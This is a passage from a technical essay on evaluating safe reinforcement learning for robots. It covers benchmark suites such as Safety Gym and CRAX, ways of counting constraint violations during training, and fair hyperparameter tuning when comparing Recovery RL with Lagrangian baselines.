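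P3O probably gained some of its speed from the overshoot. In these experiments its cost penalty started at 0.01 and could grow by 10 percent at each increase, so it would need about 48 increases in a row to reach 1. Until then the agent learns almost as if the cost didn't exist. RewEff counts the reward from that period in full. It would be useful to add a version that counts only the reward earned while the cost is under the limit. With CumViol reported alongside the published score, P3O is a reasonable choice for training in a simulator but a doubtful one for training on hardware, whereas the published score alone would make it the obvious choice.

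### A figure and a table to publish

For tasks where a violation ends the episode, a good figure has three panels. Two stacked panels plot the success rate over the last 100 episodes and the cumulative violations, both against episodes, with a thin line for each run and no episodes left out. The third plots total successes against total violations at the end of training, with a dot for each run and a line for each method joining the averages of its settings. An idle agent at the origin and the unconstrained learner serve as reference points.

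The accompanying table gives counts for an invented example in which each method trains for 500 episodes in each of five runs. Each episode ends in a success, a violation or a time-out. All entries except the range are averages per run.

| Method | Successes | Online violations (range over runs) | Time-outs | Successes in last 100 episodes | Offline violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle agent | 0 | 0 (0–0) | 500 | 0 | 0 |
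| Unconstrained | 310 | 170 (150–195) | 20 | 88 | 0 |
| Reward penalty | 260 | 90 (60–130) | 150 | 80 | 0 |
| Lagrangian | 240 | 60 (35–110) | 200 | 78 | 120 |
| Recovery | 280 | 25 (5–70) | 195 | 85 | 120 |
| Recovery, strict threshold | 30 | 1 (0–3) | 469 | 8 | 120 |

With the same offline data, the recovery method has more successes and fewer violations than the Lagrangian one, though its worst run had more violations than the Lagrangian average. Compared with the reward penalty, it has 20 more successes and 65 fewer online violations, but 55 more violations once the offline ones are included. It therefore does less total harm only if a supervised offline violation is less than about 0.54 times as harmful as an online one. The strict setting would have the highest success-to-violation ratio computed from the average counts, at 15.5 against 10.8 for the ordinary recovery setting, but its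 469 time-outs make it a poor choice.

If episodes continue after a violation and the designer has set a cost limit, the same layout works with final return in place of successes. The violation columns become the cost rate, the mean overshoot and the worst single episode, and reward efficiency replaces the count of late successes.

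## Choosing test environments: Safety Gym and its successors

Even when a figure shows every run and every violation, its usefulness for comparing methods depends on the tasks. If a task is so easy that a careless agent violates no constraints, or so hard that a careful agent learns nothing, all methods look alike. Most researchers take their tasks from a few shared suites, and Safety Gym influenced most of those.

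### Safety Gym's robots, tasks and dangers

OpenAI released Safety Gym in November 2019. Each environment places one of three simulated robots in a cluttered arena. Point moves over flat ground with one control for turning and one for driving. Car has two separately driven wheels that it must coordinate even to go straight. Doggo has four legs with three controls each.

Each robot can face any of three tasks. In Goal, it drives to a marked circle, and a new circle appears elsewhere when it arrives. In Button, it presses whichever of several buttons is highlighted. In Push, it moves a box into the circle. The reward includes a bonus for progress towards the target, so the robot gets feedback at every step.

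The dangers include hazards, which are circles on the floor that the robot can drive through but that incur a cost. Vases are light blocks that the robot must not touch or move, and pillars are rigid barriers. In Button tasks, the robot incurs a cost for pressing a wrong button or touching a gremlin, which is a fast-moving object. Each combination of robot and task has three levels, with no dangers at Level 0, some at Level 1 and many at Level 2. That makes 18 environments with costs, plus nine at Level 0 where researchers can check that an algorithm learns the task at all.

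Safety Gym rearranges the layout at the start of every episode, so an agent can't succeed by memorising one arena. The number of layouts in a recovery method's offline data therefore depends on how many episodes the data comes from. Recovery RL used 8,000 offline transitions for its navigation tasks, which in Safety Gym would fill eight full episodes and cover eight layouts. Splitting the same number of transitions into shorter recordings would cover more layouts.

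Safety Gym environments return a cost at each step but set no limit on the total. Ray and colleagues chose a limit of 25 per episode for their experiments, with episodes of 1,000 steps, so an agent could spend up to 2.5 percent of its time in violation. They trained Point and Car for 10 million steps, or 10,000 episodes, and Doggo for 100 million steps. For researchers with less computing power, they recommend a set of six environments that covers each robot, each task and each level with costs at least once.

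### What the first benchmark found

The main result concerned constrained policy optimisation (CPO). At each update, CPO looks for the best small policy change that keeps the expected cost within the limit, and it recalculates the penalty on cost from scratch. A Lagrangian method instead carries its multiplier over from one update to the next. CPO's more direct treatment of the constraint had looked better in the 2017 paper that introduced it, whose first author, Joshua Achiam, also worked on Safety Gym.

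The order reversed on Safety Gym. CPO failed to meet the limit in virtually all the environments, while the Lagrangian methods met it more or less reliably. Ray and colleagues blame approximation errors in CPO, and infer that their tasks are harder than those previously used to test it. Their implementation also left out a learned failure predictor that the original CPO used to adjust the cost.

The Lagrangian methods gave up return to comply with the constraints, especially in the crowded arenas. The Lagrangian version of TRPO earned 0.51 of PPO's return at Level 1 and 0.15 at Level 2, while CPO earned 0.95 and 0.62.

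These scores are mainly of historical interest. Ray's group ran three seeds per environment and tuned the settings by hand, warning that better tuning might improve the results. All the algorithms were also on-policy. The group notes that methods without a memory of past experience must keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them. This makes them weak baselines for a recovery method that stores its experience.

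### The suites that followed

Safety Gym connected to its physics simulator through mujoco-py, which lost support after 2021. Safety-Gymnasium connects to the same simulator directly, and Tomilin and colleagues call it the most widely used benchmark for safe learning in continuous control. It keeps Safety Gym's three robots and three tasks, and adds a racing car, a four-legged "ant", tasks with speed limits, tasks seen through a camera, and tasks where several agents control one body. In another group of tasks, two robot hands throw and catch a ball, with a cost whenever certain finger joints leave their permitted range.

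*Safety-Gymnasium* reports that PPO exceeded the limit on all 26 single-agent tasks, reaching 1.3 to 38 times the limit, so its limits do bind. But the ranking of methods from 2019 did not carry over. CPO finished above the limit on 12 of the 20 navigation tasks, and so did the Lagrangian version of TRPO, one of the two methods that had looked reliable in Safety Gym. The Lagrangian version of PPO finished above it on six.

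*Bullet-Safety-Gym* (Gronauer, 2022) collects 16 environments on a different physics engine. A ball, a car, a drone and an ant each circle inside a boundary, gather apples while avoiding bombs, reach goals among obstacles, and run down an avenue under a speed limit. Gronauer measures safety only at the end of training because the environments are meant for training a policy in simulation and then moving it to a robot. They can also be used to study safety during training, but Gronauer leaves that outside the scope of the work.

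CPO ended within the limit on 13 of the 16 tasks in this suite, the same number as the Lagrangian version of TRPO, which earned more return than its constrained rivals on most tasks. Gronauer attributes CPO's good result to shrinking the exploration noise towards zero over training, whereas Safety Gym's runs kept it constant. This schedule helps the agent meet the limit at the end of training but does much less to prevent violations during training, because the noise is largest early on, when the agent knows least. Even with this schedule, no algorithm in the comparison got through training without violations, and Gronauer suggests that on-policy methods of this kind may be unsuitable for exploration on real robots.

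CRAX runs its simulation on graphics processors and has eight tasks at three levels each. The navigation and speed-limit tasks are based on Safety-Gymnasium, and the new ones include walking under a low ceiling and stepping around hazards on a path. Tomilin and colleagues compared simulation speed on three tasks shared by both suites, using the same machine. Safety-Gymnasium peaked at 3,000 to 20,000 steps per second. CRAX peaked at about 340,000 on one task and a million on the other two, which is 25 to 180 times as fast. Safety-Gymnasium was faster when only a few copies of the environment ran at once. The group's full evaluation took two weeks on one processor and would have taken close to a year on Safety-Gymnasium.

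This speed makes wide searches and many repeated runs practical, but it comes from simulating thousands of robots in parallel. In CRAX's standard setup, 2,048 copies of the robot follow the same policy between updates. If the first policy drives each copy into a hazard once, the count reaches 2,048 before the first update. A single robot could have updated its critic after the first accident. A low violation total in CRAX is therefore good evidence about learning in a simulator but weaker evidence about learning on one robot in a laboratory.

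### Why scores don't carry over

The same task name can refer to different problems. On Point Goal at Level 1, PPO's cost per episode was about 48 in Safety-Gymnasium and 100 in CRAX, where the arena has walls, more goals and denser hazards. Tomilin and colleagues deliberately made the CRAX versions harder and say that scores on these tasks are not comparable. *Safety-Gymnasium* also changed Safety Gym's physical models of Point and Car to stop them from oscillating, so Car scores from the two suites are for slightly different robots.

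The same cost limit can be stricter on some tasks than on others. CRAX sets the limit at 25 on every task, but its episodes last between 200 and 2,000 steps. If each unsafe step costs 1, that allows violations on 12.5 percent of steps in the shortest episodes and 1.25 percent in the longest. Cost is also defined differently across tasks. A Safety Gym step costs 0 or 1, while the cost on several CRAX tasks grows with how far the robot intrudes into the forbidden region.

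The implementation affects results even on the same task. *Safety-Gymnasium* compared its own implementations with those OpenAI published with Safety Gym, reporting return as a fraction of PPO's and cost as a multiple of the cost limit.

| Task | Method | Newer code: return, cost | OpenAI's code: return, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal, Level 1 | PPO with Lagrangian | 0.47, 1.50 | 0.66, 0.77 |
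| | TRPO with Lagrangian | 0.72, 0.91 | 0.65, 0.94 |
| | CPO | 0.78, 1.10 | 0.81, 1.99 |
| Humanoid Velocity | PPO with Lagrangian | 0.72, 0.76 | 0.07, 0.09 |
| | TRPO with Lagrangian | 0.72, 2.38 | 0.05, 0.01 |
| | CPO | 0.71, 0.01 | 0.05, 0.19 |

PPO-Lagrangian exceeds the cost limit on Point Goal in one implementation and meets it in the other. On Humanoid Velocity, OpenAI's code gives very low constraint costs because the humanoid barely learned to run. Comparing a baseline's score from one implementation with a new method built on the other could therefore be misleading.

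Tomilin and colleagues tried to remove these differences by training the Lagrangian version of PPO on Ant Velocity in both CRAX and Safety-Gymnasium, with the same speed threshold, cost limit and number of steps, and ten seeds per suite. In both suites, the agent converged to a return near 3,000 with a cost that fluctuated around 25. But the CRAX agent reached its plateau after about 1 million steps, against 1.9 million in Safety-Gymnasium, and overshot the cost limit less on the way. The simulators handle contact differently, and the two PPO implementations differ in network size and in how they bound actions. These details hardly affected the final scores but did affect violations during training, so a count of training violations probably transfers between suites even less well than a final score.

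### Running a recovery method where costs accumulate

Recovery RL was built for tasks where a violation ends the episode, such as two-dimensional navigation and block lifting. In Safety Gym, the episode continues after a robot drives through a hazard, and the robot is allowed a limited number of unsafe steps. To run Recovery RL there, a researcher has to rework the safety critic, the risk threshold and the rule for switching to the recovery policy, or change the environment.

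Take the critic's target first. The original critic scores every unsafe state as 1, so a proposal that will certainly clip the edge of a hazard for one step gets the same score as one that will cross it for ten. To tell them apart, the critic has to learn the expected sum of future costs:

$$Q_c(s_t,a_t) = c_t + \gamma_c\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[Q_c(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}) \mid s_t,a_t\big].$$

With no discount, the two proposals score 1 and 10. The critic can also guide the robot out of a hazard, because states near the exit have lower values than states in the middle. The offline recordings must continue past the first violation so they can include examples of the robot getting out.

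This critic resembles the cost critics that many Lagrangian methods use, so if the recovery method does better, the gain comes from the switching and not from better risk estimates. Keeping the old target is simpler, but the agent then tries to avoid every unsafe step even though the problem permits 25. It will probably have a low cost rate and a low return, so a fair test would also give the Lagrangian method a limit close to zero.

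The old target does not work with CRAX's graded costs, because its factor $(1-c_t)$ assumes that each cost is 0 or 1. A step with cost 2 would give $2 - \gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}[Q_{\text{risk}}]$, so greater danger ahead would lower the estimate. A researcher can convert each cost to 0 or 1 for the critic, but this removes the difference between a graze and a collision, which the benchmark's score includes.

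The threshold has to change along with the critic. On the old critic, a threshold of 0.3 was a discounted probability. On the new one it is an amount of cost, and a 3 percent chance of a ten-step crossing is enough to reach it, so the agent would hardly ever be free to act. Using the cost limit as the threshold would be too permissive. With a cost discount of 0.99, the critic's horizon is about 100 steps, so a policy that spreads 25 unsafe steps evenly over a 1,000-step episode has a value of about 2.5. A threshold of 25 would tolerate 250 unsafe steps per episode. The threshold therefore needs tuning, and the baselines should be tuned with the same effort.

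The switching rule can also take account of what the agent has already spent. With an undiscounted critic, the agent would hand over to the recovery policy when the expected cost of the rest of the episode exceeds the remaining allowance:

$$Q_c(s_t,a_t) > d - \sum_{k=0}^{t-1} c_k .$$

An agent that has used 20 of its 25 allowed steps would become much more cautious, so the task policy needs to observe the remaining allowance. Otherwise, the agent sometimes executes a proposal and sometimes overrides the same proposal in what looks like the same state, and the relabelled records contradict each other. PPOSauté, one of the baselines in CRAX, similarly adds the remaining allowance to its observations.

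This rule is also meant to keep each episode under the limit of 25, whereas a Lagrangian agent has to meet the limit only on average. Partly because of this stricter goal, the recovery method should overshoot less and earn less reward. A paper could report a version with a fixed threshold alongside it to show how much of the difference comes from the stricter goal.

A rule that returns control to the task policy as soon as its proposed action looks safe can send the robot in and out of a hazard many times near the boundary. Using a lower threshold for returning control than for taking it away would reduce this, but it adds another setting to tune.

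A simpler option is to end each episode at the first unsafe step. This leaves the recovery method unchanged but alters the task, so published scores no longer apply and the researcher must rerun every baseline. It also changes the agent's incentives. In the block-lifting tasks, an early violation could spare a clumsy agent further negative reward. In Safety Gym, a competent agent earns positive reward as it moves between goals, so it loses reward when an episode ends early, and even an agent trained with PPO has a reason to avoid hazards. The gap between PPO and the recovery method would probably shrink.

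Ray and colleagues warn that methods that correct actions directly can be sensitive to how a robot's controls work, and that the controls they chose may not be the best. A recovery policy can brake Point with a single control but must coordinate two wheels to brake Car, so success on Point is weak evidence of success on Car.

The effect of the learner can also be mistaken for an effect of recovery. Recovery RL is off-policy, while the standard baselines in these suites are on-policy. Tomilin and colleagues found that SACLag, an off-policy Lagrangian method, ended with a cost of 5.4 on Point Goal and 0.4 on Ant Velocity, far below the limit of 25, while its on-policy counterpart came closer to the limit and got more reward. These are final costs, not training totals, but they show a large difference in safety between two methods that have no recovery policy. A recovery method built on SAC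 should therefore be compared with a Lagrangian baseline that also uses SAC.

### Tasks that can't separate methods

The clearest warning sign in a test environment is a cost limit that never binds. On CRAX's Humanoid Height (walking under a low ceiling) and Walker Pathway (stepping around hazards) at Level 1, PPO, which ignores cost, ended with costs of 20.2 and 15.0, under the limit of 25. It also stayed under the limit on Walker Pathway at Level 2, with 21.8. By the suite's own rule, PPO won Humanoid Height at Level 1 and Walker Pathway at Level 2, which it could do only if the constraint had no effect.

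Unconstrained SAC exceeded the cost limit on Humanoid Height at Level 1, but PPO did not, so the check for whether a limit binds has to use the same underlying learner as the method under test. The choice of environment also depends on the paper's claim. PPO's cost of 20.2 is within a limit of 25, but if the paper counts every intrusion, a recovery policy still has many to prevent. Otherwise, the researcher can lower the limit until the unconstrained learner exceeds it.

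Tasks can also be too hard to compare methods usefully. On Doggo Button at Level 1, none of the eight constrained methods in *Safety-Gymnasium* earned more than 6 percent of PPO's reward, and most earned about 1 percent or less. Differences in their violations mostly reflect different ways of failing to walk. Averaging such a task with the others would be a mistake, because a method can score well on safety there without learning anything.

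Closely grouped final scores are a less reliable sign that a task is uninformative. On Humanoid Velocity, the same eight methods earned between 0.64 and 0.73 of PPO's reward, and all but one met the limit. But in CRAX's version of the task, most methods overshot the limit during training and then recovered, as described in the section on summing violations. Final results don't show this overshoot, so judging whether a task is informative for a claim about training requires the learning curves.

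Recovery methods also need to be compared with a hand-written rule that brakes when the sensors show a hazard close ahead, a baseline the suites don't supply. In Goal and Push tasks a robot can usually stay safe by stopping, so this rule might do as well as a learned recovery policy. If it does, results on that task aren't evidence that learning to recover helps. Gremlins make a better test, because a robot that stops in their path still gets hit.

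### Picking a set

Test tasks should suit the claim being tested. For a robot that must halt after an accident, the main tests should end each episode at the first violation and count the episodes that end this way, as the original Recovery RL tasks do. For a robot that can back out of a forbidden zone and continue, Safety-Gymnasium's navigation tasks are closer to the real problem. A cost limit below 1 helps connect the two kinds of test, because a policy that meets it cannot commit a violation in every episode. The apple-gathering tasks in Bullet-Safety-Gym have a limit of 0.2, so if costs are whole numbers, a policy that meets the limit can touch a bomb in at most one episode in five.

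A researcher should first train the unconstrained version of the learner on each candidate task and look at the whole training curve. A task is useful if this learner completes it and violates the constraint often enough that a reduction would be visible. At least one constrained baseline should also make progress on it. The researcher should drop tasks that don't meet these criteria and list them in the paper with the reasons. This selection has to happen before the new method has run, because afterwards it's easy to find a reason to drop any task on which the method did badly.

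The test environments should vary more in the type of danger than in layout. Five arenas whose only hazards are stationary circles mostly repeat one test. A better set would include a fixed hazard, a moving hazard, a limit on the robot's own motion, such as its speed, and a fragile object to handle. It also needs a second robot that is harder to control, because the recovery policy may work only where braking is easy.

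Training length should also fit where the method is meant to train. If the claim is that a method can learn on hardware, the violations in the first few hundred episodes matter most, and they will be hard to see in the results of a 500-million-step run. If the method will only ever train in simulation, a run that long is fine, though it's then less clear why violations during training matter.

For a recovery method, a reasonable set might include Object Extraction with and without its moving obstacle, Point Goal and Car Goal from Safety-Gymnasium, Point Button for its gremlins, and Ant Velocity. The two Object Extraction tasks would keep their original rule that a violation ends the episode. The other tasks would let costs accumulate, with one set of runs at a cost limit of 25 and another at a limit near zero. Every baseline would be rerun in the same codebase, including an unconstrained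 off-policy learner and its Lagrangian version. If the recovery method wins only on the tasks that end at a violation, the paper should limit its claim to such tasks. Another method would then be a better choice for a robot that can continue after a violation, such as a delivery robot that can back off a carpet.

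## Tuning every method fairly

After choosing the tasks, a researcher has to choose hyperparameters for every method. These are numbers set before training, such as a learning rate or a risk threshold. Tuning means trying several values and keeping the best, and the tuning budget is the number of settings and runs that a method gets before its reported runs. If a new method gets fifty tries and the method it is compared with runs on old default settings, the comparison may mostly measure the difference in tuning.

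### The numbers each method depends on

After each measurement of the cost, $\hat J_c$, a Lagrangian method updates its multiplier $\lambda$ by this rule, where $d$ is the cost limit:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat J_c - d)\big).$$

Someone has to choose the starting value of $\lambda$ and the step size $\eta$. Suppose an agent has found a dangerous shortcut that takes 100 unsafe steps per episode, the limit is 25, and the agent stops using the shortcut only once $\lambda$ reaches 15. If $\lambda$ starts at 0 and $\eta$ is 0.01, each update adds 0.75, so the agent keeps using the shortcut for 20 updates, or 20,000 unsafe steps at ten episodes per update. With $\eta = 0.1$, $\lambda$ reaches 15 after two updates. But if the policy needs five more updates to change its behaviour, $\lambda$ will have reached 52.5 by then, and the agent may stop attempting the task.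 Starting $\lambda$ at 15 would avoid both problems, but that value isn't known before training.

This weakness has been known for years. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) traced violations during training to the multiplier's oscillation and overshoot, and proposed the update that PPOPID uses. According to Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, both plain and PID Lagrangian methods still violate constraints often, partly because they are sensitive to their parameters.

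*CSPO* (2026) tests this directly by varying the multiplier's starting value and learning rate for both its own method and the Lagrangian version of PPO. A high starting value often made the Lagrangian agent too conservative, and a low one could cause long violations or make the cost oscillate. The Lagrangian agent's learning curves also depended more on the learning rate than the proposed method's did. Because the paper proposes a competing method, the size of the gap deserves some suspicion, but the pattern matches the arithmetic above.

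A recovery method depends on its risk threshold and risk discount, which together set how early the recovery policy takes over. Both range from 0 to 1. A penalty weight has no natural range because it has to outweigh the reward, and rewards can be any size. In the Recovery RL navigation tasks, the agent starts about 50 units from the goal and its reward is minus the distance, so the reward for an early step is about −50. In the block-lifting tasks, the reward for a step is −1. The best starting multiplier for the Lagrangian baseline was 5,000 on one navigation task and 50 or less on both block-lifting tasks. Stooke's group proposed a way to make tuning independent of the relative scales of reward and cost.

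### How the Recovery RL experiments chose their settings

Thananjeyan and colleagues say that they tuned Recovery RL and all the baselines "to ensure a fair comparison". They did it in this order:

1. They tuned the risk discount and the risk threshold for Recovery RL.
2. They gave the same pair to the baselines that use a safety critic, so that every critic would be trained in the same way.
3. With the pair fixed, they tuned the penalty weight of the Lagrangian baseline, the reward penalty and RCPO. RCPO is a method that subtracts the critic's risk estimate, times a multiplier, from the reward at each step.
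4. They derived the remaining settings. SQRL, the method of Srinivasan and colleagues, took the Lagrangian baseline's multiplier. RSPO, whose multiplier follows a fixed schedule down to zero, started from twice that value.

They repeated this for each task and kept the setting with the best success-to-violation ratio, which they also report. The chosen settings are below, with the risk discount listed before the threshold. Pairs in bold differ from the baselines' pair.

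| Task | Baselines | Recovery RL, model-free | Recovery RL, model-based | Penalty weight: Lagrangian / reward penalty / RCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 0.8, 0.3 | 0.8, 0.3 | 0.8, 0.3 | 5,000 / 1,000 / 1,000 |
| Navigation 2 | 0.65, 0.2 | 0.65, 0.2 | 0.65, 0.2 | 1,000 / 3,000 / 5,000 |
| Maze | 0.5, 0.15 | 0.5, 0.15 | 0.5, 0.15 | 100 / 50 / 50 |
| Object Extraction | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.75, 0.25 | **0.85, 0.35** | 50 / 50 / 50 |
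| Object Extraction, dynamic obstacle | 0.85, 0.25 | **0.85, 0.35** | 0.85, 0.25 | 20 / 25 / 10 |
| Image Maze | 0.65, 0.1 | 0.65, 0.1 | **0.6, 0.05** | 10 / 20 / 20 |
| Physical robot | 0.55, 0.05 | 0.55, 0.05 | not run | 1,000 / not run / not run |

The table doesn't quite match the described procedure. In three of the six simulated tasks, one version of Recovery RL used a pair that no baseline used. This was the model-based version, which plans ahead with a learned model, on Object Extraction and Image Maze, and the model-free version on the task with the moving obstacle. No simple rule, such as copying the model-free version, explains all three rows.

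Object Extraction matters most, because there the model-based version beat every competitor on both successes and violations. Its discount factor and threshold trigger recovery up to six steps before an unavoidable violation, since $0.85^6 \approx 0.38$ exceeds 0.35. With the baselines' pair, the critic's score passes the threshold only four steps ahead. The baselines shared their pair with the model-free version, which did much worse than the model-based one on this task. The paper doesn't report how the baselines perform with the model-based version's pair, and they might have done better or worse.

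The planning horizon of the model-based version also varies, from 5 steps on the first two navigation tasks to 15 on the maze and the block-lifting tasks. Thananjeyan's group describes the discount and threshold as the only hyperparameters tuned for Recovery RL, so they may have chosen the horizon by judgment rather than by a search, but the paper doesn't explain the choice.

It also doesn't say how many settings each method got. The group says that it tuned the penalty weights "heavily", which suggests real effort on the baselines, but that could mean five values or fifty. The paper doesn't say whether the ten reported runs were separate from the tuning runs, or how the group chose the settings for the physical robot. If the group tried several values on the robot itself, the arm's collisions during those trials are missing from the plots.

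### One pair for every critic

There is a good argument for using the same pair for every method. All the methods use SAC as the base learner, and most use a critic trained by the same procedure on the same offline data. The remaining difference is how each method uses the critic. If each method had its own discount, a better result could come from a better critic, so it would not show that the recovery policy helped.

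The methods share the threshold less fully than it appears, though, because each uses it differently. Recovery RL compares it with the score of every proposed action. The Lagrangian baseline compares it with the critic's average score, and only to decide whether to raise or lower the multiplier. An agent whose actions mostly score near 0 but sometimes score 0.9 could have an average of 0.2. With a threshold of 0.3, Recovery RL would block the dangerous actions, while the Lagrangian baseline would lower its multiplier. This may be why the group found that the starting multiplier strongly affects the Lagrangian results, since a loose threshold lets the multiplier fall from a well-chosen starting value. The threshold has no effect on RSPO, because RSPO's multiplier follows a fixed schedule and subtracting a constant from the objective doesn't change which policy is best.

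The best discount may also differ between methods. A switching rule needs a critic that clearly separates safe actions from unsafe ones. A Lagrangian agent learns from how much the critic's risk estimate changes with the action, so the estimate needs to vary even at some distance from danger. With the maze's discount of 0.5, a collision that is sure to happen in five steps scores only 0.03, which gives a Lagrangian agent almost nothing to learn from at that distance. Figures in the Recovery RL paper show estimated risk rising more gradually near obstacles as the discount increases. A Lagrangian baseline might therefore work better with a higher discount than Recovery RL does, but the procedure did not tune its discount separately.

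The tuning disadvantaged SQRL the most. SQRL ran with a discount and threshold tuned for Recovery RL and a multiplier tuned for the Lagrangian baseline, which has no filter. Because SQRL's filter already rejects risky actions, it probably needs a smaller penalty than that baseline. SQRL is also the baseline most closely related to Recovery RL, so its results after a separate search would be the most useful to see.

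Running two comparisons would address both objections with little extra work. The first gives every method the same discount and threshold, and tests how best to use a given critic. The second lets each method search for its own discount, threshold and penalty weight, and tests which method a user should pick. The published experiments are a fairly good version of the first, but the abstract's claim of a 2 to 20 times more efficient trade-off between violations and successes reads like a result of the second.

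### What the sensitivity experiment can show

The group answers part of this criticism by plotting final successes and violations on Object Extraction for many settings. They vary the penalty weight for the Lagrangian, reward penalty and RCPO baselines, and the threshold and discount for model-based Recovery RL. They conclude that Recovery RL appears less sensitive to its hyperparameters "for the $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ values we consider".

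The plot is strong evidence against the suspicion that the baselines lost because of an unlucky penalty weight. A reader can check whether any of the other weights does as well as Recovery RL. Because each point shows the success and violation counts separately, this check doesn't depend on their ratio.

This comparison can't show that Recovery RL is easier to tune in general. Measured sensitivity depends on how far the experimenter varies each hyperparameter, and there is no common scale for comparing a change in a threshold from 0.25 to 0.35 with a change in a penalty weight from 50 to 500. Any method can look robust if the tested values are close together. Recovery RL's steadiness also holds only for a fixed discount.

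The baselines kept the inherited discount and threshold, so the experiment doesn't test whether tuning those two values for each baseline would have helped. It also leaves out SQRL, RSPO and the model-free version of Recovery RL. It covers only Object Extraction, the task on which model-based Recovery RL looked best. The version with the moving obstacle, where Recovery RL had fewer successes than its nearest rival, would have been a harder test.

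### What a wider search changed in CRAX

Tomilin and colleagues had the computing power to search more widely, and their results show how much a ranking of methods can depend on default settings. CRAX took its PPO settings from Brax, an earlier simulation library whose defaults suit robots that walk without safety constraints. The group varied one setting at a time on the easiest level of Point Goal, Point Push and Reacher Reach, with three runs per value. One sweep covered the settings that the methods share, and another the settings specific to each safety method.

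The clip range, which limits how much a single PPO update can change the probability of an action, had the largest effect. Its default was 0.3. The entropy coefficient, which sets how strongly the policy is rewarded for staying random, mattered nearly as much. Each cell below gives the final reward on Point Push, with the final cost in parentheses. The cost limit is 25.

| Method | Default settings | Clip range 0.1 | Entropy coefficient 0.02 |
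|---|---|---|---|
| PPOLag | 25.3 (24.6) | 81.2 (24.9) | 70.1 (25.0) |
| PPOPID | 31.4 (25.2) | 81.4 (25.1) | 69.7 (24.9) |
| P3O | 34.0 (25.3) | 82.1 (25.9) | 74.5 (25.7) |
| FOCOPS | 50.3 (24.2) | no clip range | 29.3 (24.8) |

FOCOPS wins easily with the default settings, as it did on this task in the suite's main results, which use the same defaults. With a clip range of 0.1, the other three methods beat it by a wide margin. They even earn more reward than unconstrained PPO, which earned 64.5 at the default clip range while incurring a cost of 227.7 per episode. FOCOPS has no clip range, but it has a comparable setting that penalises large policy changes. The best value of that setting raised FOCOPS's reward only to 71.2.

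The entropy column shows the problem with shared settings more clearly. Raising the coefficient from 0.005 to 0.02 more than doubled the reward of three methods and cut that of FOCOPS by two fifths. Even when every method gets the same value, the choice of value decides which one earns the most reward. This weakens the case for giving every baseline Recovery RL's discount and threshold. All the methods in those experiments also used SAC with an entropy coefficient fixed at 0.2. The best coefficient for the Lagrangian baseline might have been lower than for Recovery RL, because random actions do less harm when a critic can veto them.

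Final cost changed little in most of the sweeps. On Point Goal and Point Push, PPOLag, PPOPID and FOCOPS finished no more than about 1.5 above the limit in all but one configuration. There were more exceptions on Reacher Reach, such as a cost of 32.0 for PPOLag without an entropy bonus. P3O exceeded the limit there under its default settings and reached 49.8 with a lower learning rate. PPOSauté's results depended on one setting, the budget discount. At 0.95 it violated the constraint on all three tasks, and at 0.999 it satisfied the constraint but collected negative reward on Point Goal and Point Push.

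In CRAX, raising PPOLag's multiplier learning rate tenfold changed its final cost on Point Goal only from 24.5 to 25.0. This seems to contradict *CSPO*, which found the Lagrangian version of PPO quite sensitive. Both results could hold if the learning rate mostly changes the path the multiplier takes during training, and the multiplier eventually settles at a similar value anyway. The published sweeps would miss a difference in the path because they report only final reward and cost. CRAX also started the multiplier at 0 in every run, so it did not test other starting values.

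Three runs per value is a small sample, and the group found that three runs could mislead on Point Push and Reacher Reach. With its default settings, PPOPID earned 31.4 on Point Push in one sweep and 20.8 in the other, which trained for longer. A gap of ten points on this task is therefore weak evidence of a real difference, and the apparent benefit of tripling PPOLag's multiplier learning rate, from 32.1 to 39.4, could be chance. The jump to 81 is about five times the ten-point gap and appears in three methods, so it is very unlikely to be noise.

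Changing one setting at a time also misses combinations. Nobody tested a clip range of 0.1 together with the higher entropy coefficient, and the multiplier sweep used the old clip range. A researcher who wants the best PPOLag performance on Point Push should probably search again around the new clip range.

### Telling readers about the search

A list of final settings is the minimum, and some recent papers report more. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) has an appendix section on baseline hyperparameters and tuning budget. Its method, Canary, bounds the probability that an episode's cost exceeds a limit. The appendix lists which settings all the methods share and, for the PPO-based baselines, which ones vary by task. Canary and its two closest baselines, one of which is CPO, all use CPO's trust-region settings. The new method therefore takes these settings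 from an older one, the reverse of the Recovery RL experiments, so any bias from sharing should work against the new method.

The same paper shows why readers need to know the size of the search as well as its outcome. One baseline, CPPO, is a Lagrangian version of PPO that limits the average cost of the worst episodes. It needed a control gain of 600 on one task, 60 on another and 15 on a small frozen-lake grid. On the grid, it broke the limit in 35.4 percent of episodes over the second half of training, against a target of 2 percent, while unconstrained PPO broke it in 30.8 percent. When a constrained method is less safe than an unconstrained one, either the method can't handle the task or the search missed the right settings. Knowing how many settings were tried, and over what range, would help a reader decide which, but a list of the chosen values doesn't.

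*Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) sets a different kind of example by reporting what its sweep can't support. The method adds a danger signal from a model that interprets camera images to the update of the Lagrange multiplier. To test whether the multiplier's learning rate could explain any improvement, the paper varies that rate, with three seeds per setting. The settings also differed in how often the agent consulted the image model, and the paper concludes that this mismatch rules out a causal comparison of final costs. The sweep does show that the added signal had little effect on the multiplier. The signal contributed at most 0.0039 to an update, while the gap between cost and limit was never smaller than 0.02. Checks like this take little extra work, and for a recovery method the equivalent is to log how often the recovery policy takes over at each threshold.

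### A protocol and its price

For a fair search, the researcher lists the hyperparameters to tune for each method, including those of the underlying learner, and the range of each before running the new method. The search should use a logarithmic scale for penalty weights, since good values can differ by a factor of several hundred between tasks. Every method then gets the same number of hyperparameter combinations and the same number of runs per combination. A Lagrangian method with its own discount, threshold and multiplier has three hyperparameters to search, while Recovery RL has two. A grid would cover three dimensions very thinly, so it is better to draw combinations at random from the ranges.

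The researcher also fixes the selection rule in advance, so that the choice does not depend on judgment after seeing the results. The rule has to use both return and violations. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a good example. To choose a fixed multiplier, it tries eight values from 0.3 to 1,000 and finds the largest value up to which the mean final return stays above 75 percent of the return with no penalty. Among the values up to that point, it keeps those whose return is not clearly below the unpenalised return, allowing for two standard errors, and picks the one with the lowest violation rate.

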